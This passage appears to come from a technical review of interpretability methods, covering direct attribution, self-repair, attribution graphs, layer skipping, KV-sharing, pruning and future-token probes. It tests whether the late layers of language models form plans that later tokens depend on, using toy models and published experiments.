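In this example, a three-layer model has read "Someone who handles financial records is" and is predicting the next token. Its stream at "is" has two numbers and starts at (0, 0), every multiplier is 1, and rescaling divides by the vector's length. The unembedding rows are (5, 0) for "an", (0, 0) for "a" and (−5, 5) for "accountant". Layer 1 detects the profession and adds (0, 4). Layer 2 adds half of the second number to the first, contributing (2, 0). Layer 3 increases the first number by 2 minus half its value, contributing (1, 0). The final stream is (3, 4), with length 5, so after rescaling the scores are 3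 for "an", 1 for "accountant" and 0 for "a".

| Layer | Adds | Direct credit for "an" | Direct credit for "accountant" | Fall in the score of "an" if we remove the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 |

For the last column, we replace the layer's output with zeros, let the later layers recompute and keep the divisor at 5. Removing any layer costs the same, yet the direct credits for "an" are 0, 2 and 1. Layer 1 gets nothing because it works entirely through layer 2. (The three losses add up to 3 only by accident, since layers 1 and 2 both answer for the same contribution.)

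Direct attribution tends to favour late layers because they have few layers above them through which to act indirectly, and because they write in coordinates that the unembedding reads. Oskin (2026) measured this in *Through the Looking Glass*, using a 12-layer model built like GPT-2 Small. The later half of the layers received about twice the direct credit of the earlier half. But removing the 16 most credited components from the later half changed 32 percent of predictions, compared with 29 percent for the earlier half. The imbalance in credit did not appear in every other model Oskin tested.

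### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how much a score would change if a layer's output changed slightly and all later layers responded. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that an ordinary gradient mixes direct and indirect effects. In the toy model, raising layer 1's second number by 1 raises the score of "an" by 0.25, so its value of 4 gives a credit of 1, which equals the drop in score when the layer is removed. Layer 2's credit of 1 combines a direct effect of 2 with an effect of −1 through layer 3. The experimenter has to block the gradient at the components in between to isolate the direct effect.

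A gradient can also be close to zero where the output has levelled off, even if the layer was needed to get it there. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), address this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as a vector of zeros, to the actual value $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

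The credits add up to exactly $F(x) - F(x')$, where $F$ is the target. If $x$ is the whole output of a layer, that total is the effect of replacing the output with the baseline. Integrated gradients can therefore show which parts of the output mattered, but for the layer as a whole they give the same result as removing it. Csordás and colleagues also applied integrated gradients to arithmetic and two-hop questions.

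Each layer has its own baseline in this procedure, so the layers' attribution scores may not add up to the model's final probability. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) makes them add up by following a single path through the hidden states. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", the layers up to layer 12 of 16 together contributed 0.96 to the probability of "capital". For "anoi", the second piece of "Hanoi", the final layer alone contributed 0.59. But the default version of the method reduces to the difference between successive logit-lens probabilities, and Nguyen acknowledges that it ignores a layer's effects through later layers. It therefore misses stored plans, as the logit lens does.

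### Later layers compensate for a removal

Removing a layer doesn't reliably measure its direct credit, because later layers can change what they add. Layer 2 of the toy model has a direct credit of 2, but removing it lowers the output by only 1, because layer 3 then adds 2 instead of 1. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues studied how later layers compensate for a change to an earlier one, using a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. They replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then remeasured each layer's direct contribution to the leading token's score. After they replaced the attention output of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more than before. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where later changes restored about 70 percent of the lost score.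 When they replaced the attention output of layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from later feed-forward parts. These parts normally lower the leading token's score, and they lowered it less when an attention layer no longer raised it.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports the same thing on ordinary text, in several families of models, when a single attention head is removed. In one illustration, a head's direct credit is 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so later computation has made up 0.3. The amount made up varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss. The rescaling step may account for 30 percent of it, because removing a head often shortens the stream, and a smaller divisor enlarges everything that remains. The toy model exaggerates this effect. If we remove layer 1 and let the divisor change,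 the final stream is (2, 0) and the score of "an" rises from 3 to 5.

In Oskin's model, removing the most credited components had only 42 to 50 percent of the effect that their credits predicted. A small effect from removing a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer contributed nothing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation of self-repair than a later layer detecting a missing plan and recomputing it. They gave four models statements to judge as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. They then weakened the signal from those neurons in steps until they had reversed it. Of 81 later directions they tested, 68 responded in proportion to the change, and 52 of these moved against the signal. Such a direction already counteracts the signal in the undisturbed model, so removing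 the signal also removes the counteraction. Layer 3 in the toy model works this way, subtracting half of what layer 2 wrote whether or not anyone has intervened.

The proportional rule held only up to a full reversal of the signal, and the main evidence comes from one kind of question. Still, the rule means that a late layer's increased contribution after an intervention does not show that the layer had a backup plan. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten heads that retrieve earlier text from Pythia-410M, one at a time, made backup heads contribute more and almost completely stopped other heads from suppressing copying.

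### Erasing can look like content

Some components delete what earlier ones wrote, which frees space in the residual stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model. One head in the first layer writes a vector that remains in the stream through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight heads remove about 91 percent of it by writing roughly its negative.

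Direct attribution credits the first head with promoting certain tokens and the erasing heads with opposing them. Across 30 text samples, the two attributions had a correlation of −0.70. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61 percent of the first head's apparent contribution.

The researchers then looked for prompts on which the method would go wrong. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the method gives the first-layer head substantial credit for favoring "bottom" over "top". But when they gave that head input from 300 unrelated texts, its credit stayed about the same, so its output favored "bottom" regardless of the prompt. They found the same result on three other prompts, while the credit of other high-scoring heads changed sharply under the same test.

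A late layer that erases stored information would be easy to mistake for part of a strategy. Suppose layer 40 stores "accountant" and layer 75 deletes it after use. Direct attribution would show layer 75 strongly lowering the score of "accountant", which could look like a strategy of avoiding the word. Hiding the stored vector from layer 75 would expose the mistake, because the layer would then have nothing to erase. When Janiak and colleagues hid the first head's output from the erasing heads, 91 percent of that output remained after the third layer's attention, compared with 12 percent normally.

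Opposing contributions can also cancel within a single layer. For a prompt ending "The appropriate next action is to", *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports a net credit of 0.7 for the final layer. Features related to verifying and checking contributed 3.5, but other features, including those for "assume" and similar verbs, offset most of that. The final layer can use these features only to choose the next token, even though they may sound strategic.

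### Credit for one token leaves out later ones

All of these scores depend on which token is the target. In the three-layer model, layer 1 has a credit of 0 for "an" and 4 for "accountant", so an experimenter who attributes only "an" would miss its contribution to "accountant". The stored number that separated "pilot" from "baker" in the earlier toy model would have no direct credit for any token, because the unembedding gives it zero weight.

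Direct attribution still fails when the later word is the target. McGrath and colleagues note that only components at the same position have a direct effect on an output. Anything stored at "is" therefore gets zero direct credit for a word the model chooses at a later position, even if that word depends on it entirely.

Oskin's measurements show that a component's credit for predicting one token reveals little about its effect on later ones. At a single position, Oskin kept only the components with the most credit for the next token, typically 57 of them, and removed the rest. This did about a quarter as much damage to that token's prediction as keeping a random set of the same size. For the following 16 to 512 tokens, the damage was almost equal. Oskin concludes that the rest of the model is not mainly storing information for later tokens. But because both versions removed nearly everything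 at that position, the comparison alone shows only that the components credited for the next token have no special value for later ones. The damage to later tokens was small in both cases, but an average over ordinary text could hide greater damage to the few words that depend on a plan.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs partly solve the problem of the target by tracing influence through learned features. A transcoder is a separate network that researchers train to reproduce the output of a model's feed-forward part using such features. Most features are inactive on any given token, and each ideally stands for one recognisable concept. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones.

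For a given prompt, they fix the attention patterns and the rescaling divisors at their actual values. The influence of one feature on another then becomes linear, and the strength of the connection from source $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the fixed routes from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads. Each feature's input is the sum of its incoming connections, so a researcher can follow them back from an output token to the words of the prompt.

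Such a graph includes the indirect effects that direct attribution misses. For example, an 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Its features for "Analytics" contributed mostly through other features, in layer 13 and above, that promote an "A" in the right place, then "DA" and finally "DAG". In tests on many features, influence over all paths predicted the effect of deleting a feature much better than direct attribution did.

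An attribution graph begins with one output token, but it can contain a feature for a word that has not appeared yet. In Qwen-3 14B, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that raised the score of "an". Changing those features had much less effect when they froze the other features and left only the direct route to the output.

Holding attention patterns fixed leaves a large gap in the graph. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to it. The graph can also miss some of a plan's influence, because it omits any effect an earlier state has through its keys.

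In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) fill part of this gap by splitting each match between a query and a key into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. In the "Sally" example, the important heads attended to names, specifically those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of those heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. Other heads appeared to compensate here too. When the researchers held the attention patterns of these other heads fixed, they got the same result by changing fewer than half as many heads. The method does not yet show automatically why a head did not attend to other positions. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes another way to trace the causes of attention, which needs only one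 run of the model and no transcoder.

A transcoder may also compute the right output differently from the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the graph's version of the model and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. Long chains of features are therefore less reliable than short ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through the model's own feed-forward neurons instead, which removes this source of error.

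### Choosing a target, a position and a test

The difference between two scores is usually a better target for attribution than a single score. Subtracting the score of "a" from that of "an" cancels any change that raises every score equally, as can happen when a component is removed. It also credits components that help "an" by suppressing "a". *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) acknowledges that attributing a single score misses this suppression.

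The right position depends on what the late layers might be doing. To test whether they apply a plan, one can attribute the score of "an" minus that of "a" at "is". To test whether they pass one on to later positions, one can add "an" to the text and use the next prediction as the target. A suitable target is the score of "accountant" minus that of "architect", because both nouns take the same article. One can then calculate how much credit the late-layer states at "is" receive for this difference, using either a gradient that runs through keys and values or a graph that also accounts for attention patterns. The final layer at "is" must receive exactly zero credit, which provides a check on the code.

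A swap between matched prompts can confirm the result. The experimenter runs the model on "Someone who designs buildings is", saves what the late layers add at "is", and inserts it at the same place in the run about financial records. Swapping the whole stream would also bring in what the lower layers wrote, so a change in the later noun would not show that the late layers had contributed. The experimenter keeps "an" in the text and lets all later computation respond to the swap. If the score difference moves towards "architect", the late layers at "is" have passed on information that the later word depends on.

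If the swap has no effect, later components may be compensating for it. Researchers can test this by repeating the swap with those components fixed at their original outputs, while leaving the attention path that would carry the plan free to change. Varying the strength of the swap also helps distinguish two kinds of compensation, because a component that normally offsets the signal would respond in proportion from the start, while a backup component would respond only after the signal had fallen far enough.

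## Skipping or cutting off late layers and measuring the effect on later tokens

When an experimenter skips a layer, that layer adds nothing to the residual stream at the chosen positions, and the layers above it run as usual on what is left. Skipping works on any text and for each layer, whereas swapping a late layer's output requires a matched second prompt and a later word that differs between the two prompts.

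### Skipping up to a chosen position

Choose a fixed text and a cut-off position $c$. Run the model normally and keep its next-token probabilities $p_t$ at every position. Then run it again with layer $s$ switched off at all positions up to $c$ and working normally after that:

$$\bar h_t^{\,s} = \bar h_t^{\,s-1} \quad \text{for } t \le c$$

The bars mark the second run. Now compare the two runs separately at the cut-off and beyond it:

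$$D_{\text{present}}(s) = \lVert p_c - \bar p_c \rVert_2 \qquad D_{\text{later}}(s) = \max_{t > c} \lVert p_t - \bar p_t \rVert_2$$

Each is a straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities. Because the text is fixed, any change after $c$ must have travelled through keys and values. If the late layers only refine the next-token prediction, they should score high on $D_{\text{present}}$ and close to zero on $D_{\text{later}}$. A late layer that passes on a plan should score well above zero on $D_{\text{later}}$, at least in texts where the plan matters. As with attribution, the final layer must score exactly zero on $D_{\text{later}}$.

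In the four-layer toy model that stored "pilot" at the word "is", the two measures give different results. The values in the table rest on the assumptions that layer 2 writes everything in the stream up to that point and that layers 3 and 4 add the same amounts at "is" as before.

| Layer skipped at "is" | Probability of "a" (normally 0.98) | Probability of "pilot" one token later (normally 0.999) |
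|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.999 |

Skipping layer 2 hardly affects the prediction of the current token but leaves the prediction of the next one split between "pilot" and "baker". Skipping layer 4 worsens only the prediction of the current token.

### The results on Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 70B with ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. Besides the output probabilities, they recorded how much the skip changed what each higher layer $l$ added to the stream:

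$$\frac{\lVert u_t^l - \bar u_t^l \rVert_2}{\lVert u_t^l \rVert_2}$$

They took the largest change over all positions and prompts, since a deep layer might matter only now and then.

Skipping a layer in the second half (roughly layers 41 to 80) barely changed what any layer computed at later positions, apart from a few layers at the very top. It also changed later predictions much less than skipping a layer in the first half did. The second half still mattered for the current token. When a layer was skipped at every position and all predictions were counted, second-half layers were about as important as first-half ones. Even then, skipping one of them had little effect on what the layers above it added. So the upper layers seem to adjust the current prediction separately and hardly build on each other's results.

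Several other measurements change at about the same depth. In the first half, each layer's addition is a fairly constant fraction of the stream's length. Near the middle that fraction drops, especially for attention, and it rises again only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the stream grows longer as layers add to it, but this drop is abrupt. Through much of the first half, the additions also point partly against the existing stream, which suggests erasure, while from the middle on they tend to reinforce it. In the logit lens, the divergence from the final distribution starts to fall at this depth, and the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the model's starts to rise.

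The Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Instruction tuning made every layer of the 70B model somewhat more important for later predictions, but the difference between the halves remained. The difference was smaller in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. Unlike the others, Qwen 3 32B had lower layers that hardly used each other's results from earlier positions. Most of the combining across positions started at around layer 40 of 64, where one layer moved a large share of the information. Skipping this model's late layers still had little effect on later predictions, but it would be misleading to say that its second half only refines the next-token prediction.

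The exceptions near the top of Llama deserve more study. Layer 80 can't affect later positions, but the few layers just below it do. They might be passing on useful information, or they might be maintaining the representation of the text's first token, where Llama models put their surplus attention. The skip applies to the first token too, so an experimenter could exclude that token from the skip and see whether the effect on later positions disappears.

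Ten maths problems are also a small and unusual sample. A worked solution states each intermediate result, so the model can usually predict later tokens from the text itself, with little help from a hidden plan. Taking the maximum over positions helps only if the sample contains a position where the plan matters. The test also skips only one layer at a time, so if layers 60, 63 and 67 all wrote the same plan, skipping any one of them would change very little.

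### Harder problems do not shift the work upwards

If the late layers worked out strategy, difficult problems should give them more to do. To check this, Csordás and colleagues averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its effect $e_l$ on later positions:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l \, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

If half of the total effect came from layer 20 and half from layer 60, this depth score would be 40. The score did not rise with difficulty on MATH, a set of competition problems, or with the number of facts a question links together in MQuAKE. The test used 20 questions at each MATH difficulty level and 20 at each MQuAKE chain length.

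They also replaced the state of a single token, after a given layer, with an uninformative average, and measured how much the answer changed. If the model performs the operations in an arithmetic problem one after another, the number needed for the last operation should matter up to a higher layer than the number needed for the first. In Llama, all the numbers stopped mattering at about the middle of the network. The results for two-hop questions were less clear, but still showed no sign that the answer depended on the second half of the network reading earlier tokens. The Qwen models used more layers, but again used about the same number regardless of the question.

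This is evidence against late layers doing extra planning on hard problems, but it is weaker than it looks. A harder problem usually has a longer written solution, and each step may be no harder than a step in an easy problem's solution. In that case, the model can spread the extra work over more tokens without using more layers per token.

The architecture doesn't force this pattern. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, and these used more layers for later steps, especially when trained to predict only the answers and not the questions. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of data produced only a marginal change. One possible reason is that ordinary pretraining includes a lot of unpredictable text, and matching those probabilities takes up the upper layers.

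They also trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model seems to do similar work in smaller steps. This makes it less likely that large models have a planning stage near the top that smaller models lack, though they tested only one pair of models.

### Freezing, scrambling and swapping earlier states

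Skipping only one layer lets the others compensate. In 2024, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested broader changes on four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, altering the states of all earlier tokens from some layer $k$ upwards while leaving the current token alone.

In the freezing experiment, all layers above $k$ used the earlier tokens' states from layer $k$. The scrambling experiments replaced those states with vectors of the same length, either random or made by shuffling the original numbers. The third change removed attention from the upper layers and kept only their feed-forward parts.

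| Change above layer $k$ | What upper layers can still read from earlier tokens | Naming a country's capital | Sums with single-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Everything known by layer $k$ | No loss when it covers about the top 50% | No loss when it covers the top half |
| Random or shuffled states | Nothing meaningful | No loss when it covers about the top 30% | No loss only in about the top 10% |
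| No attention | Nothing | Similar to shuffling | Chance level in every case |

Freezing is the most direct test of whether late layers pass anything on, because it withholds only what they added at earlier positions. Scrambling also destroys what the lower layers wrote there, so it tests whether the upper layers need to read earlier tokens at all. In the sums, most of the upper half does need to read them, but their mid-network version is good enough. This is what one would expect if upper layers apply information that lower layers formed.

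Removing attention ruined performance on the sums, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the model needs attention all the way up because every number is critical. Their scrambling results make this hard to accept for the top few layers, because if random vectors in the top 10 percent do no harm, those layers can't be getting much from the earlier numbers. A likelier explanation is that attention normally adds something there whatever it reads, and without it the feed-forward parts receive states unlike those in training. In any skipping experiment, a large effect may come from lost information or merely from an unfamiliar state, so a second disturbance of the same size but with different content is needed as a control.

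They also swapped the states of single words between prompts. For example, while the model was answering "What is the capital of Italy?", they replaced the states of "Italy" at one layer with those of "France". The model switched to "Paris" when the swap was in the lower two-thirds of the layers but still answered "Rome" when it was in the top third, so by that depth the upper layers no longer needed information about the country from its original position.

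That result covers an answer the model gives almost immediately. A word it needs 50 tokens later is a different case, because each new position has to retrieve the word again and might do so at any layer. The models also differed on longer tasks. In SQuAD, where the model must find an answer in a paragraph, Llama2-7B lost no accuracy when the freeze began at layer 20 of 32, and Yi-6B lost none when it began at layer 25. Mistral-7B matched its normal accuracy only when the freeze left the first 30 layers untouched. Freezing alone can't show whether Mistral's late layers pass information to later tokens or its upper layers work poorly with input from lower layers.

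### Deleting and reordering whole layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed layers at every position and swapped neighbouring layers. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on a million tokens of general text. Depending on the model and the layer, 72 to 95 percent of the top predictions stayed the same. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that the order of some operations hardly matters. The first layer was indispensable. Belrose and colleagues had found the same in 2023, and deleting any other layer barely raised the average error in their tests. In the Pythia models, swapping the last two layers also severely damaged the predictions.

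Lad and colleagues used this and other measurements to propose four overlapping stages. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. The next group builds up features of the context, which may help with the current prediction or later ones, while the prediction improves little. From about the middle, many components raise the scores of particular next tokens. The last layers mainly suppress unsuitable tokens and features, and adjust how confident the prediction is. The researchers tracked the third stage by counting neurons that strongly raise the scores of a few tokens. These neurons appear around the middle, become most common at about 85 percent of the depth, and then give way to neurons that lower scores.

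The proposal places features for later tokens in the second stage, before the late layers. The deletion experiment doesn't test this, because it compares each prediction with the normal one without separating effects on the current token from effects on later ones. Lad and colleagues also warn that averages over so many tokens may hide what happens to particular kinds of token. If a stored plan decides one token in 500, and losing it lowers that token's probability by 0.5, the average probability falls by 0.001, too little to notice in a plot. An experimenter looking for plans should report the worst-affected tokens as well as the mean, and read them to see what they have in common.

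### Retraining without the late layers' keys and values

One way to avoid the problem of unfamiliar states is to block the suspected route permanently and retrain the model. If performance then recovers fully, the route was not strictly necessary.

Qiao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *SwiftKV*, did this to make models cheaper to run. They chose a layer $l$ and computed the keys and values of every layer above it from the output of $l$:

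$$k_t^j = W_K^j h_t^l, \qquad v_t^j = W_V^j h_t^l \qquad \text{for all } j > l$$

The formula omits a rescaling step. The upper layers still process the current token in full and can attend to earlier ones, but their output at one position affects other positions only through the sampled token. This is the same rewiring as in freezing, but applied to every token and followed by training. The computational savings come from prompts, where the software can skip the upper layers at every position except the last.

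They then trained the query, key and value matrices of the affected layers, less than 10 percent of the weights, to reproduce the original model's output. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this took about 680 million tokens and three hours on eight GPUs. The averages below cover seven tests, five of them mostly multiple choice and two with written reasoning.

| Share of layers, from the top, that no longer supply later positions | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-14B, average | Qwen2.5-14B, GSM8K |
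|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 82.6 | 77.4 | 90.4 |
| 25% | 73.6 | 81.4 | 76.2 | 84.8 |
| 50% | 72.7 | 79.5 | 69.9 | 79.3 |
| 62.5% | 66.1 | 68.9 | – | – |

At 25 percent, the average loss was under half a point for the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, and at 40 to 50 percent it was generally one or two points. Llama-3.1-405B lost 0.7 points at 50 percent. Losses grew quickly beyond that, so the layers just below the middle evidently supply something that later positions need. Qwen2.5-14B lost 1.1 points at 25 percent and 7.4 at 50 percent. Qiao and colleagues suggest this is because the states in Qwen change more between 50 and 75 percent of the depth than they do in the other models. The first few layers of Qwen's last third fall within that range, so they may pass on more than the same layers in Llama.

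The table also shows larger losses on GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning, than on average. With half of its layers cut off, Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.1 points on GSM8K but only 0.6 on the ordinary multiple-choice version of MMLU. The upper layers may therefore pass on some information that helps with longer answers, though small errors also have more chances to accumulate in a longer answer.

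A good score after retraining doesn't prove that the original model didn't use the route. The retrained matrices may extract from layer $l$ something that the original model passed on from higher up, or the upper layers at each new position may compute it again. The method limits this compensation because the layers up to $l$ keep their original weights, and each key or value is only a linear function of their output. Whatever later positions now receive must therefore already be present at layer $l$ in a form that a single matrix can read. This would be a serious obstacle to passing on a plan that first forms in the late layers and that later text needs.

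The tests are the main limitation because none of them requires the model to make a decision without stating it and then act on it hundreds of tokens later. A model could therefore lose that ability and keep nearly all of its score.

### Models built this way from the start

Some developers design models so that the last layers cannot pass information to later tokens through attention. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes one, a model with about 3 billion parameters that runs on phones and other devices. The top 37.5 percent of its layers have no key or value matrices and use the keys and values of the layers below. This cuts the memory for stored keys and values by 37.5 percent. It also cuts the wait for the first token by about as much, because the upper layers don't have to process the prompt.

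Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026. Its two small versions for mobile devices, E2B and E4B, share keys and values across their later layers, as Raschka explains in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*. Gemma's layers alternate between attending to nearby tokens and attending to the whole text. According to jianyuh (2026), in *Gemma 4*, each of the last layers reuses the keys and values of the most recent non-sharing layer of its own type. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* states that sharing, together with using the same vectors as keys and values in some layers, reduces the memory for whole-text attention by up to 37.5 percent. Wilkinson (2026), in *[Gemma4] Enable Fast Prefill Optimization*, added an option to vLLM, a program for running models, that makes the sharing layers skip the prompt entirely.

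A KV-sharing layer can still apply a plan because it keeps its own queries, as Raschka notes in *kv sharing*, and can use them to look up what lower layers stored. With the prompt-skipping option on, the late layers have no states at most prompt positions, so a monitor can't read late-layer states there.

The loss in quality is harder to establish than the savings. Apple reports that the device model matches or beats open models of similar size, but those models differ in training data and much else. A fair comparison would train the same model twice, with and without sharing. The SwiftKV figures roughly indicate how much quality a finished model loses when it is converted. A model trained with sharing from the beginning may lose less, since its lower layers can learn to prepare whatever later positions will need. For the same reason, the success of these designs shows that a capable small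 model can do without the route, but not that models with the route ignore it.

### Pruning and long reasoning

Developers also shrink models by deleting layers, often late ones, at every token position. The smaller models frequently keep most of their accuracy on multiple-choice tests. If they lose much more on long reasoning, late layers might seem to carry strategy.

Deleting layers can reduce accuracy much more on tasks that require long reasoning. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) deleted one to three layers from two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. Qwen3-8B's accuracy declined only gradually on MMLU. It fell much further on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that can take thousands of tokens each. With up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, the model scored about 45 percent after losing one layer and 15 percent after losing two, averaged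 over three ways of choosing the layers. After the deletions, letting it reason for longer no longer helped much.

The interpretation depends on which layers were removed. One of the three methods removed layers near the middle of Qwen3-8B, another started just below the final layer and worked down, and the third merged neighbouring layers. When late layers were removed, the model got stuck repeating itself in 53 percent of answers after one deletion and 87 percent after two, up from 10 percent. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions almost eliminated the verbatim repetition, but accuracy stayed below that of the intact model, and the gap widened as the reasoning got longer.

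Wang and colleagues also had another model count certain habits in s1.1-7B's answers to AIME24. Of these habits, breaking a problem into subgoals is the closest to strategy.

| Layer removed from s1.1-7B | Subgoals per answer | Checks of the work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| One near the middle | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| The one just below the final layer | 4.2 | 0.4 |

Removing the late layer reduced subgoals far less than removing the middle one did, but it reduced checking more. If the late layers held the overall approach, one would expect the opposite. This is only a hint, because the test used 30 problems and an automated judge, and a second late deletion brought subgoals down to 2.1. The accuracy results are also mixed. After light fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored higher on AIME24 without a late layer than without a middle one (60 percent against 43), but s1.1-7B scored lower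 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems (45 percent against 61).

In any case, pruning can wreck long reasoning without touching any plan. Suppose it makes each prediction slightly worse, so that the model commits a fatal error once in every 2,000 tokens. A one-token answer is then safe 99.95 percent of the time. A chain of 5,000 tokens gets through unharmed with a probability of

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^{5000} \approx 0.08$$

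Multiple choice would look untouched and long reasoning would collapse, even if the missing layers had only ever refined the next token.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing certain single layers substantially lowered accuracy on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, even though the test scored only the first token of the answer and so required no sustained reasoning. These were often the same layers whose removal lowered accuracy on GSM8K. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were near the middle of the network. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing layer 23 of 28 produced many unbalanced brackets in computer code. Even when a closing bracket comes long after the opening one, the layer could be using the opening bracket in the earlier text, so it need not carry a plan to close it.

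Fine-tuning only partly restored Llama-3.1-8B after a quarter of its layers were removed. It recovered to about 91 percent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63 percent on tasks where it had to write an answer. In a separate trial, training all the weights of a pruned version on GSM8K brought its score on that test to 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent for the intact model. Even much longer retraining may not restore full performance. A published Llama model with half its layers removed and about 94 billion tokens of further training reached 23.9 percent, roughly half the original's score.

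The SwiftKV experiment also used Llama-3.1-8B, so its results can be compared with the pruning results. In this model, the usual pruning criteria pick mostly late layers. Deleting a quarter of the layers removes both their work on the current token and whatever they pass to later tokens, and it lowers performance on written answers by more than a third. SwiftKV cut only the route from the top quarter of layers to later positions, and the GSM8K score fell from 82.6 to 81.4. The two projects trained their models differently and did not target exactly the same layers, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the damage from pruning comes from losing the late layers' work on the current token.

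## Decoding later words from hidden states

Cutting off a layer can show that later text depends on it, but not what information the layer held. A probe can test for specific information, such as the word the model will write three tokens later. If a probe could read such words from the late layers but not from the lower ones, that would be some evidence that late layers form plans. But probes can often predict later words for reasons unrelated to planning, and most of the effort in a good probing experiment goes into ruling those out.

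### Training a probe for each layer and distance

The experimenter lets the model continue a large number of texts, always taking its most likely token, and saves the residual stream at every layer. For each layer $l$ and distance $k$, the experimenter then trains a probe to predict token $t+k$ from the stream at position $t$:

$$\hat p_{t+k}^{\,l} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{Norm}(A_{l,k} h_t^l + b_{l,k})\big)$$

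With $k=1$, this has the same form as the tuned lens. With larger $k$, training fits the matrix $A_{l,k}$ to extract information that helps predict a more distant token. Five distances in an 80-layer model require 400 probes. Plotting their accuracy on unseen text against $l$ gives one curve for each distance.

Raw accuracy means little, because a probe that always guesses a comma will sometimes be right. The curve needs to be compared with baselines that use less information than the hidden state contains.

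| Baseline | What it receives | What it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Nothing | Common tokens |
| Recent text | The last few tokens, say four | Stock phrases and local grammar |
| Next token | The model's next-token probabilities and a table of which tokens usually follow which | Later tokens that follow from the next one |

The next-token baseline matters most for late layers, whose states largely determine the next-token probabilities. If $B(y \mid x)$ is how often $y$ follows $x$ in general text, this baseline gives the token after next a probability of

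$$\sum_x p_t(x)\, B(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a model has read "Madison Square Garden is located in" and gives "New" a probability of 0.9. If "York" follows "New" 60 percent of the time, the baseline gives "York" a probability of at least 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6). A probe could match that probability even if the hidden state encoded only "New" and nothing about "York".

The training and test texts should also cover different topics. If both include articles about New York, the probe can learn that "York" tends to come soon after a state that identifies Madison Square Garden. It can then predict "York" whether or not the model has made that association. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) mentions the general problem that a probe can learn to do the task on its own.

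### Future Lens

In an early experiment of this kind, Pal, Sun and colleagues (*Future Lens*, 2023) studied GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model from 2021. They trained linear probes on 100,000 token positions, for each layer and for distances of one to four tokens ahead. For a more powerful readout, they also inserted a single hidden state into a separate run of the model, whose prompt consisted of ten trained vectors, and let the layers above process it.

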